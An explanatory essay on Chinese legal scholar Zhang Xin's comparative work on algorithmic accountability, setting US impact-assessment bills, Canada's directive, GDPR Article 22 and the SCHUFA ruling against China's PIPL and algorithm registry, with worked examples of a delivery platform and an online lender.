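# Zhang Xin's comparative studies of US and EU algorithmic accountability law

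## Who Zhang Xin is and why Chinese scholars study foreign algorithm law

Zhang Xin (张欣) is a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) in Beijing. Zhang studies how the law can govern algorithms that rank, score or sort people and make decisions about them, and what China could learn from other countries' approaches. Zhang mainly compares the United States and the European Union, focusing on three legal tools: impact assessments, which require an organisation to examine a system's likely harms before using it; rights to understand or contest an automated decision; and audits of the system itself.

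The name 张欣 is common in China. This Zhang Xin is the associate professor of law at UIBE whom Yang and Liu (2024), in *AI revolution*, quoted for the state-run newspaper China Daily. The university's own news site reposted the article and introduced Zhang as a member of the school. Three of Zhang's articles bear directly on algorithm law:

- 从算法危机到算法信任 ("From Algorithm Crisis to Algorithm Trust"), in the journal of the East China University of Political Science and Law (华东政法大学学报), 2019, no. 6.
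- 算法解释权与算法治理路径研究 ("The Right to Explanation of Algorithms and Paths of Algorithm Governance"), in Peking University Law Journal (中外法学), 2019, no. 6.
- 算法公平的类型构建与制度实现 ("Types of Algorithmic Fairness and Their Institutional Realisation"), also in Peking University Law Journal, 2024, no. 4.

Zhang has also proposed a system of algorithmic impact assessments for China. "From Algorithm Crisis to Algorithm Trust" is Zhang's overview of the field, and its subtitle refers to several schemes of governance and a "localised path" (本土化路径). In *算法信任的法律性质*, an article on the legal meaning of trust in algorithms, Huang Weiwen (黄, 2025) still lists it among the representative Chinese works.

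Zhang (张, 2024), *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现*, classifies algorithmic fairness by whom it concerns (individuals or groups) and when it applies (at the start, during the process, or in the outcome). Judging Chinese rules by this scheme, Zhang finds them unsystematic, hard to apply and short of tools, with gaps in their coverage of general-purpose AI. Zhang proposes a ban on discrimination as a minimum, supplemented by a list of protected characteristics that can change over time, a predictable test for discrimination, and assessments of whether using the algorithm is lawful and necessary.

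### What accountability means for a delivery rider

Algorithmic accountability is a set of legal duties that require those who build or use an algorithm to examine it, justify it and answer for its effects. Food delivery in Chinese cities is an everyday example, which Sheehan (2024) describes in detail in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank.

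By 2020, some 6 million riders worked in China's food-delivery industry, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 percent of the market. Machine-learning systems assigned orders, chose routes, set delivery times and calculated the pay for each trip. The companies often tuned these systems to push both time and pay as low as possible, and riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to keep up. Accountability rules would require a company to check whether its time limits endanger riders, tell a rider why the system cut a payment, and bear the consequences when the system causes harm.

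Pressure for such duties came from a long exposé of delivery riders' conditions that the magazine Renwu published in September 2020, which spread across Chinese social media within days. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" time, but many commentators thought this merely moved the burden onto the customer. In July 2021 seven government agencies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" and adopt a "moderate" one. Article 20 of China's subsequent rules on recommendation algorithms protects the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who worked on those rules told Sheehan that the Renwu article was the reason for the provision.

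Meituan reported to the regulator that its system now makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. This is the company's own description, and Sheehan had only anecdotal evidence about the riders, which suggests that their work is still gruelling and precarious. An accountability rule can evidently get a company to change its algorithm and describe the change, but the company's filing cannot show whether the change helped riders.

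The Chinese scholar Shen Weiwei (沈) uses the term more narrowly. In *算法透明原则的迷思*, Shen treats accountability as the leading example of regulation after the fact and prefers it to transparency, which regulates in advance. Shen argues that transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and should have only a supporting role. Impact assessments, which Zhang studies, also take place before launch, so if Shen is right about regulating in advance, the objection applies to them as well as to the publication of source code.

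### The laws under comparison

The American text that comes up most is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2019 and again, in new versions, in 2022 and 2023. All three bills would have required companies to assess the impact of their automated systems, but none became law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since May 2018 and includes protections against automated decisions. It gives little detail on what form an explanation of such a decision should take. *AI可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐*, a law article from Taiwan, attributes a wide debate among lawyers and computer scientists to this lack of detail. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, regulates online platforms and puts the heaviest duties on the largest of them.

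China adopted its Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in August 2021. Until then, some people had argued that platforms should not be liable for their algorithms' decisions because the algorithm was a neutral technology. According to China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021), the PIPL ruled out that defence.

Four agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, then issued rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. Under these rules, users may turn off recommendations, delete the tags a service uses to profile them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights. Companies may not charge "unreasonably" different prices based on who the customer is.

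These rules also require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to intervene manually so that lists of trending topics suit "mainstream value orientations". Sheehan traces these requirements to a dispute that began in 2016, when the founder of ByteDance said that its news app, Toutiao, needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its readers. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, replied that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. According to Sheehan, the rules were originally meant to control content, and protections for users and workers were added during drafting.

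Bundtzen (2022) is harsher in *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, accusing China of "hijacking the policy reasoning of digital governance" to tighten its hold on online speech. The history of Article 20 counts against reading the whole regulation that way, since its provision for riders had little to do with speech. But Bundtzen's charge is a fair warning to anyone who compares laws by their vocabulary, because a law can grant a right to an explanation and, a few articles away, impose a duty to promote approved news.

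### Two foreign approaches

Chinese legal journals usually present the American approach as scattered and the European one as comprehensive. In *美国算法治理政策与实施进路*, Karman Lucero (陆凯), a fellow at Yale Law School's China centre, gave Chinese readers a first-hand account of the American approach. He describes a decentralised and shifting system in which federal and state legislatures, courts, industry bodies and campaigning organisations each govern part of the field, by both reinterpreting old law and making new law.

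Wang Yi (王, 2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, still contrasts the strict risk tiers of the EU's AI Act with a permissive American policy that leaves room for innovation. Wang reports the standard criticisms that the European approach raises the cost of entry for small firms and that the American one leaves people open to data abuse and discrimination. In Wang's account, China's problem is instead that its AI provisions are scattered across separate laws with no common purpose, which leaves gaps in some areas and duplicate rules in others.

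Zhang touched on this contrast indirectly in remarks to China Daily. Zhang said that whoever writes the more compelling rules will gain a competitive edge in AI, and that in the earlier round of regulation, on social media, the EU "reaped many regulatory dividends" through the Brussels effect. The Brussels effect is the spread of European rules abroad, which happens because global companies often find it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere than to follow several. These remarks concern influence and do not address whether European rules protect people better than American ones.

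Zhang also said that global AI governance still relies heavily on non-binding measures, that self-regulation by companies is widely seen as insufficient, and that more binding law will come. On this question, at least, Zhang's view seems closer to the EU's approach than to that of the US.

### How foreign models reach Chinese regulators

Chinese scholars study foreign law partly for national prestige and, more practically, because regulators ask them for help and they draw on what they have read. The CAC has long experience of controlling online content but less expertise in the law and engineering of AI. According to Sheehan, it may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. Some offer general comments, others write commissioned reports, and a few draft provisions themselves. The draft then circulates among the CAC's other bureaus and the relevant ministries, goes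 out for public comment, and returns to the ministries before the final version appears. Foreign ideas can enter at several of these points, most easily at the beginning, when a bureau has identified a problem but has not yet drafted any text.

Zhang's two 2019 articles came out just as this kind of advice was becoming useful. In *算法悖论与制度因应*, Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (许 and 程, 2022) call 2021 the generally accepted first year of Chinese algorithm governance, so Zhang was writing about two years before the main rules existed. Xu and Cheng also remark that Chinese scholars had written a great deal about what the rules should be, including comparative work like Zhang's, but had done very little empirical research on how people experience algorithms.

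According to Sheehan, an expert pointed the CAC to a foreign example, New York City's directory of algorithms, during the consultations on the recommendation rules. A mayor's executive order had required city agencies to disclose the algorithms they use in making decisions, and the directory outlines each one's purpose, how it works and the types of data that went into it. One entry covers a "growth model" for assessing teachers, which predicts how well students should do, given their earlier results, disabilities and economic disadvantage, and compares the prediction with their actual results.

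The rules that came out of those consultations created an algorithm registry (算法备案). A provider whose algorithm can sway public opinion or "mobilise" society must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing must include the algorithm's name and type, the form of service, the setting in which it operates and a self-assessment report. The CAC published the first batch of filings in August 2022, each with a short, non-technical description much like a New York entry.

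New York's directory and China's registry have little else in common. The directory covers public agencies and lets residents see how their government uses algorithms, whereas the registry covers companies and mostly informs the state. Under the CAC's user manual for the registry, providers report whether their input data include biometric or identity information, list every dataset they trained on, and upload a security self-assessment. The CAC publishes only a fraction of this, to protect trade secrets.

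The registry now also involves safety requirements unlike anything in the New York directory it was modelled on. After generative AI took off in 2023, regulators began to accept a filing only once they were satisfied that the system was safe, which made registration close to licensing. A draft standard from October 2023 set the pass marks at less than 4 percent objectionable material in any training dataset and acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of politically or socially sensitive prompts.

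Sheehan says only that New York's directory may have inspired China's algorithm registry, and there are also good candidates within China. Chinese authorities have long kept filing systems for everything from construction projects to published books, and the CAC set one up for blockchain services in 2019. The legal academic Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry as early as 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu.

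The idea of filing algorithms with a regulator had also appeared in law journals. In *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, an article on automated investment advice, Xu Feng (徐, 2019) argued that algorithms would normally remain secret, and named filing with a regulator and a right to explanation as substitutes for full disclosure. In 2021, while the recommendation rules were still in draft, the CAC and eight other departments issued guiding opinions that, according to China Justice Observer's summary, also told the authorities to promote the filing of algorithms. The New York directory therefore looks like a useful precedent for an idea that already had Chinese supporters. The episode is evidence that comparative scholarship can reach Chinese rule-makers, but it doesn't show that Zhang personally influenced them, because Sheehan does not identify the expert who raised the directory and does not mention Zhang.

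China did not adopt the duty that the New York model places on government. According to Sheehan, the Chinese rules give citizens real protection from companies but no comparable protection from the party-state. The riders' case supports this, since police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes even as ministries ordered the platforms to treat riders better.

Chinese scholars do study accountability for government algorithms. *算法行政问责的机制与评估* (2024) examines 40 European and American policies on algorithms in public administration and sorts them into eight mechanisms, including impact assessments, audits, procurement rules and bans. It finds that the Western policies yield too little information, allow only weak questioning of agencies, and create weak incentives to comply, but it still recommends that China build its own systematic regime for government algorithms.

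## Impact assessments: the American and Canadian models and Zhang's proposal for China

Zhang made the case for Chinese impact assessments in 算法影响评估制度的构建机理与中国方案 ("How Algorithmic Impact Assessments Are Built, and a Plan for China"), published in the law journal 法商研究 in early 2021. Such assessments are meant to identify a system's likely harms before launch and again while it is running. In the paper's abstract, Zhang starts from the premise that algorithms have become a new kind of social power, then explains what assessments are for, describes how the United States and Canada build them, and ends with recommendations for China.

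The premise about power helps explain why anyone would regulate algorithms in advance. Few delivery riders could bring a case over software that they had no say in and cannot inspect. A right to sue might be enough for ordinary products, but requiring the company to look for harm beforehand may do more for these riders. How much more depends on what the company must examine and whether anyone outside it sees the result.

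### The American bills

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced the first Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. Wyden called it a "critical first step" against biased algorithmic decisions (Congressional Record, 2019). The bill would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to write rules for companies with average yearly revenue above $50 million, companies holding personal information on more than a million consumers or devices, and data brokers.

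These companies would have had to assess each new "high-risk automated decision system" before using it, and each existing one as often as the FTC required. Each assessment would have had to describe the system's design, training data and purpose, weigh its benefits against its costs, and estimate the risk of inaccurate, unfair or discriminatory decisions. Companies would also have had to consult outside auditors and experts where reasonably possible, and fix any problems they found. Each company would have been free to decide whether to publish anything.

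The bill also called for data protection impact assessments, a term from the GDPR. The GDPR requires an organisation to make one when its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, for example when it uses computers to evaluate them systematically and bases significant decisions on the results. The organisation must describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If the risk remains high, the organisation must consult the regulator before going ahead. The first American bill was therefore partly European in design, which makes it an imperfect example of a separate American model.

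The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) objected that the bill's definition of "high-risk" was so broad that it covered many different kinds of system, and urged Congress to study the subject further before legislating. LegiScan's page on the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* lists the Senate bill as dead, with no action after its referral to committee.

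The sponsors rewrote the bill for 2022 after talking to dozens of experts and advocacy groups, according to the Office of Senator Baldwin's *Senator Baldwin Co-Sponsors Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). The new version centred on "critical decisions", meaning those that affect a person's access to, or the price and terms of, education, work, utilities, family planning, finance, healthcare, housing or legal services. It added reports to the FTC, a public repository of systems and 75 new FTC staff. The bill's supporters admitted in the Office of Senator Baldwin's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (2022) that there was no settled standard yet for an adequate assessment. Companies could therefore record which steps they had found impossible, and why. The 2022 bill died on 3 January 2023, according to BillTrack50's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022*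 (2022). Its 2023 successor kept a $50 million revenue threshold and also failed.

The latest version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, keeps the $50 million and one-million-person thresholds for companies that use automated systems in critical decisions. The revenue threshold is only $5 million for companies that supply such systems to them, so a small software firm cannot leave compliance entirely to its customers.

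A company would have to compare a new system with the process it replaces, including that process's known failures. It would test performance before and after launch and look for differences by race, sex, age, disability, religion, socioeconomic status and several other characteristics. If it left a likely harm in place, it would have to document a compelling reason. It would also have to consult affected groups or their advocates "to the extent possible", and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why.

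Companies would keep the full assessment and send the FTC a summary before launch and another every year. The public repository would show a small part of each summary, such as the company's name, the decision involved, the data sources and a link for appeals. Both the FTC and state attorneys general could sue. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

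Eight senators, all Democrats, sponsored the bill in June 2025. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) announced the House version that September. Both went to committee, and at the start of September 2026 LegiScan showed no further action on the Senate bill. The House bill had 31 sponsors, all Democrats, and had not advanced out of committee either. Unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, they will lapse as the earlier bills did.

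Even a law with all these provisions would rely on companies to find faults in their own products. Selbst (2021) points out in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that an assessment depends on expertise and information that only a project's creators have. An FTC official reading a summary could see that a lender had tested for bias, but would struggle to tell whether it had chosen an easy test.

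### Canada's directive

Canada has had a working impact assessment system since April 2019, but only for its federal government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are official decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have assessed systems under the directive. The directive exempts systems still in testing, and the 2021 version also exempted national security systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021).

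The assessment is an online questionnaire. In May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover why the department wants to automate, what data it will use, whom the decision affects and whether the department can reverse it. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels, and the level determines the department's duties.

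| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may decide | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Deputy head of the institution |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

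A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It must publish the final results in English and French, update them when the system changes, and publish the experts' review or a plain summary of it. Departments may instead meet the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

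The scoring has some odd effects. Suppose a system collects 90 of 169 risk points, or 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the department also earns at least 62 of the 77 points for precautions, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. The system then has 76.5 points, or 45 percent, and drops to Level II. At that level the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision, so the people affected lose one of their main protections because the department took other precautions.

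The instructions also tell departments to pick the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. On a risk question, a department that knows little about the software it bought can therefore get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it.

Still, Canada's model gives outsiders far more information than the American bills would. It also partly answers Shen's objection to regulating in advance. A Canadian assessment can describe what a system decides, what data it uses and what recourse people have, all without publishing any code. The directive also requires departments to keep monitoring outcomes after launch.

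### One lender under three laws

Suppose an online lender operates in each of the three countries in turn. It uses software to accept or reject loan applications, takes in $60 million a year and holds data on 1.2 million people.

Under the 2019 American bill, which never became law, the lender would meet the data threshold, and would also meet the revenue threshold if its revenue had averaged more than $50 million over the previous three years. Its software would very likely count as high-risk because it predicts people's finances and decides whether they can borrow. The lender would have to study the software for unfair and discriminatory results, assess the risks to applicants' data, and correct the problems it found, but it could keep the study private. If the lender were a bank, the bill would not apply, because the FTC has no jurisdiction over banks.

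Canada's directive would require nothing of the lender either, because it is a private company. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* ties the directive to administrative decisions, and a commercial loan is not one. The directive would apply if a federal department bought the lender's software to decide who gets a public loan. The department would then have to complete the questionnaire, publish the results, and secure the government's right to access and test the software for purposes such as an audit or a court case.

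In China the lender would be required by law to do an impact assessment. Article 55 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires one before an organisation uses personal information to make automated decisions, handles sensitive information (which includes financial accounts), or sends personal information abroad. The law sets no minimum revenue or number of customers, so a lender with 500 borrowers would have to assess its software too.

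Article 56 requires the lender to consider whether its purpose and methods are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how they affect people's rights and what security risks they create, and whether its safeguards are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. The lender must keep the report for at least three years, but neither article requires it to publish the report or routinely send it to a regulator. The 2025 American bill has pages on what to test, while these articles take up a few short paragraphs in the translation by Creemers and Webster (2021), and the Chinese lender could comply with them without comparing its approval rates for men and women.

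### Where Zhang's comparison fits and where it strains

Zhang's abstract describes the American and Canadian systems as centred on public services. This is accurate for Canada and for some local schemes in the United States, such as New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, but not for the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The 2019 bill, the only version that existed when Zhang was writing, applied to companies under the FTC's jurisdiction and did not cover government agencies.

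A more generous reading is possible, because many of the decisions that worry American legislators concern schooling, healthcare, housing and utilities, which people may think of as public services even when a company provides them. But the list of such decisions was added to the bill only in 2022, a year after Zhang's article. In 2021 Canada had a directive in force while the United States had a failed bill, so China could learn how assessments work in practice only from the Canadian model.

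The first draft of the PIPL, which was public in October 2020 and which Creemers, Shi and Dudley (2020) translated, already required a risk assessment before automated decision-making. Legislators had therefore included the duty before Zhang's article appeared, months before China adopted the law. Zhang may still have helped other scholars and officials to think about the duty.

China has so far only partly adopted the public-sector emphasis that Zhang may have hoped it would copy. Like Sheehan, Jian Xu of Deakin University finds that the transparency Chinese regulators promote does not extend to government decision-making. The PIPL applies to state bodies, so on paper an agency that automates decisions about people must also make an Article 55 assessment. But the agency need not publish it, so residents cannot check whether the agency complied. Publication is the part of the Canadian system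 that would help most.

### How Chinese assessments work, and their faults

China now has two main kinds of assessment. The PIPL's assessment concerns how an organisation's use of people's data affects them. The security assessment is closely tied to the algorithm registry and applies to the same opinion-shaping services.

The rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to undergo a security assessment. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued the final version of a standard whose draft had set pass marks for training data and model answers. Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes in a policy brief for a Tsinghua University research centre that the standard covers training material, the model and the provider's safety measures. The standard is not binding, and Jia expects its effect to depend on how regulators,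 developers and outside assessors use it. Jia still considers it the first document in which a national body specified what an AI security assessment should contain.

A provider could pass this kind of security assessment and still treat its users unfairly. The lender's software would probably never need one, because rejecting loan applications does not sway public opinion. *论新闻生产算法影响评估机制的构建*, an article on algorithms in journalism, finds a similar gap in news regulation. National rules concentrate on recommendation and "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media) algorithms that can influence public opinion, and leave out other algorithms that newsrooms use. The article proposes a separate assessment for news, with duties that increase with risk.

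Researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, see nearly the opposite problem. Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi (2024), in *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析*, complain that assessments cover too wide a range of algorithms and use methods that are not transparent enough. They would sort algorithms by an initial risk estimate and concentrate on complex machine-learning systems in actual use. Assessors would then look at the input data and features, the system's goals and results, the means of human intervention, and how the organisation responds when people exercise their rights.

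These complaints are compatible because the two kinds of assessment have different scopes. The PIPL requires an assessment for any automated decision that uses personal data, however trivial, while security assessments don't cover consequential systems that have no bearing on public opinion. Sorting systems by risk, as Canada does, would help with both problems. The American sponsors made a similar correction in 2022, when they replaced a loose definition of high risk with a list of important decisions.

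Chinese assessments have also tended to treat harm as a data-security problem. *欧盟数据保护影响评估制度及其镜鉴* compares the European data protection impact assessment with China's personal information security impact assessment, and finds that the Chinese one focuses on how data leaks affect people, while the European one focuses on protecting their rights. Article 56 of the PIPL is broader and mentions both rights and security. But organisations used to looking for leaks may well continue to do so, and could miss other harms, such as a lender wrongly rejecting applicants whose data it keeps secure.

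When the PIPL was new, China Justice Observer also asked what conditions trigger an assessment of a platform's algorithm and whether the public would see the report. Article 55 partly answers the first question by naming automated decision-making as a trigger. It does not specify how much an algorithm must change before the company has to assess it again, which matters for a lender that retrains its model every month.

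### What Zhang's 2024 article adds

Zhang's later article on algorithmic fairness is relevant to the least detailed part of Article 56, which is what an assessor should look for. Its proposals make most sense when read together. During the impact assessment, the assessor would use a list of protected characteristics to decide which groups to compare, and a consistent test to decide what difference counts as discrimination.

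Zhang's list would change over time and differ between settings. The 2025 American bill is similarly flexible, since it names about ten characteristics and lets the FTC add more. A Chinese list would need its own entries, such as rural or urban household registration, which affects access to many services in China and has no American equivalent. With a flexible list, companies cannot be sure which comparisons a regulator will expect next year, so Zhang's demand for predictability has to apply to changes in the list as well as to the test.

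The test is harder to design. Suppose the lender approves 60 percent of urban applicants and 42 percent of rural ones, making the rural rate 70 percent of the urban rate. American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign of discrimination, so by that standard the lender would have to explain the gap. It might reply that the gap disappears among applicants with the same income. A regulator would then have to decide whether income is a fair reason to refuse a loan or a proxy for where someone was born. Zhang's distinction between individual and group fairness describes this conflict, since treating applicants with equal incomes alike can still leave one group with far fewer loans. A review framework like the one Zhang proposes would have to settle how to treat income before the lender builds its software, or different officials will judge the same model differently.

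Zhang's last requirement, that assessments examine necessity as well as legality, goes further than Article 56 of the PIPL. Article 56 covers whether an organisation's handling of personal information is necessary, and the lender could easily show that it needs income data to run a credit model. It would be harder to show that it needs the model at all. Canada's questionnaire requires departments to give their reasons for automating, and the 2025 American bill would require companies to document the need for a new system and the failings of the old one. A comparable rule would require the Chinese lender to show that the software makes better or fairer decisions than the loan officers it replaced.

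## European rights and audits, and what China could take from them

Organisations carry out impact assessments themselves, often before anyone has applied for anything, but European law also gives people rights they can use after a computer has made a decision about them. Zhang wrote about one of these, the right to explanation, in one of the 2019 articles. Zhang also appears to have written 免受自动化决策约束权的制度逻辑与本土构建 ("The Institutional Logic and Local Construction of the Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions", 2021) and an article on algorithm audits in about 2022.

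The titles show which European tools interest Zhang and that Zhang wants a Chinese version of at least one. They don't show whether Zhang would rather ban automated decisions or give people a right to refuse them, or how independent Zhang thinks auditors should be. The papers' dates also matter, because the EU's highest court first ruled on the main European provision in 2023.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

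That provision is Article 22 of the GDPR. Its first paragraph gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic loan refusal qualifies, but a film recommendation normally would not. PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, a guide to the provision, follows the legal scholar Lee Bygrave in tracing the rule to the serious consequences profiling can have.

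The second paragraph allows such decisions in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation. This exception fails if an equally effective and less intrusive method exists.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Checks for tax fraud are an example.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the third paragraph, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain the safeguards. Under the fourth paragraph, a decision may rest on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and the organisation must have suitable safeguards.

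Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the first paragraph of Article 22 was a ban or a right that people had to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, pointed out that the choice has far-reaching consequences for individuals and the organisations using these systems. Suppose the online lender rejects 10,000 people by computer and 50 of them object. The lender has to deal with only those 50 if Article 22 is a right, but needs one of the three exceptions for all 10,000 before it starts if Article 22 is a ban.

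In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) writes that most scholars and the joint body of European data protection regulators read the provision as a ban. Mike counts Thouvenin and colleagues among the minority who thought people had to invoke it.

### The SCHUFA ruling and the content of an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines* that this was the first case on Article 22 to reach the Court.

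A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The regional data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, so the applicant went to a German court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

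The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision, but this would have left the applicant without effective protection from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score worked. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban in principle, so a company in SCHUFA's position can calculate such scores only if one of the three exceptions applies. The Court doubted that the German statute on credit scoring met the conditions for an exception, but left that question to the German court.

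Wu Yuyang (吳雨陽, 2024) summarised the case for a trade-law bulletin from National Chengchi University in Taiwan and expected it to affect suppliers of automated recruitment, medical and insurance tools as well. A company also can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Mike concludes from decisions by national courts and regulators that a human reviewer needs criteria for interpreting the result and the authority to depart from it.

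Mike goes further than the Court, arguing that a series of small automated steps can together amount to a significant decision. In Mike's view, Article 22 does not cover a person not being selected for one transaction, but it does cover a system that flags or downgrades people and so reduces their future opportunities. For a delivery rider, it would cover a lower rating that leads to fewer orders every day, but not one missed order. The argument fits how platforms manage workers, but it is a scholar's proposal and not yet settled law.

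Scholars also disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to explanation. Article 22 does not mention explanations, and Article 15 gives people a right only to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Some scholars, including Sandra Wachter, concluded that the GDPR contained no full right to explanation. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, even if the law does not call it one.

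The Court largely agreed with Selbst and Powles in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court decided that a scoring company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure it actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result, for example that an applicant would have qualified with €200 less in monthly debt.

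If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The Swedish regulator had already taken a similar position on privacy notices in 2022, when it fined the payments company Klarna. According to Mike, Klarna had listed the types of data it used for credit decisions, but not the circumstances in which it would always refuse credit.

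These explanations are of limited use for checking fairness between groups, which Zhang studies. An applicant who learns that income was decisive still can't tell whether the software rejects women more often than men. Mike also warns that companies may withhold the details a person would need to look for bias.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The draft lists the cases in which organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of starting with a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. That would remove the main obstacle to the lender using the exception, which is that it could hire more loan officers instead.

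### How China's Article 24 differs

Article 24 of the PIPL uses many of the same terms. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair. If a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision that a computer made alone.

| | GDPR Article 22 | PIPL Article 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with three exceptions | Permission, until the person refuses |
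| Explanation | Mainly under Article 15 | In the article itself |
| Human review and a chance to contest | Required for decisions based on a contract or consent | Not mentioned |
| Prices | No specific rule | No unreasonable differences between customers |
| Marketing | Separate right to object, in Article 21 | An untargeted option or an easy way to refuse |

Wang Yuan (王苑, 2022), in *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径*, focuses on the different starting points. Wang Yuan sees fully automated decisions as a source of systemic risk, and argues that organisations should have a duty to put a human in the loop without each person having to ask. Much the same reasoning supports the European ban. Rejected borrowers may not know that software made the decision, and the people who most need protection are often the least able to demand it.

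The Chinese text is stronger than the European one in some respects. Its right to refuse a computer's decision has no exception for contracts, so a lender could not defend such a decision by calling it necessary for the contract. Its right to an explanation also covers decisions that involve a human. An applicant turned down by a loan officer based on a score could therefore ask for an explanation, if the score counts as an automated decision.

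Article 24 sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't specify who must re-examine the application, or whether the lender may close it instead. Ben Zhaoqing (本照清, 2024), in *算法解释权*, calls the provision a right to explanation with Chinese characteristics, but finds it too vague about who can use it, when, and what they should receive.

Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (刘彬华 and 赵琛琛, 2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, also complain in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* that courts lack consistent rules for reviewing explanations. They want judges to check whether the decision had a major effect, whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, and whether it was detailed enough for the setting. Liability would then follow ordinary civil law. This may be the most practical of the proposals, since Chinese courts could develop such a test without new legislation.

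The SCHUFA problem could also arise in China. The PIPL defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse or evaluate a person and then make a decision. A scoring company could argue, as SCHUFA did, that it only evaluates. Chinese courts or regulators could close this gap by adopting the Court's reasoning without also adopting the European ban.

Other Chinese rules may fill some of the gaps. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, Wang Menglu (2024) describes a regime that has grown gradually across many areas of law, including the rules on recommendation algorithms. For decisions by government agencies, *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* (2025) rejects both a ban and a purely individual right. It recommends a less adversarial approach between the two, with a wider scope than Article 24 and a clearer definition of a major effect.

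### Is transparency worth requiring?

Shen argues that transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary. If Shen is right, better explanations would matter little. Shen calls rules like these "essentialist" because they assume regulators must see inside an algorithm to control it. Shen thinks a pragmatist would look at the harm and hold someone responsible.

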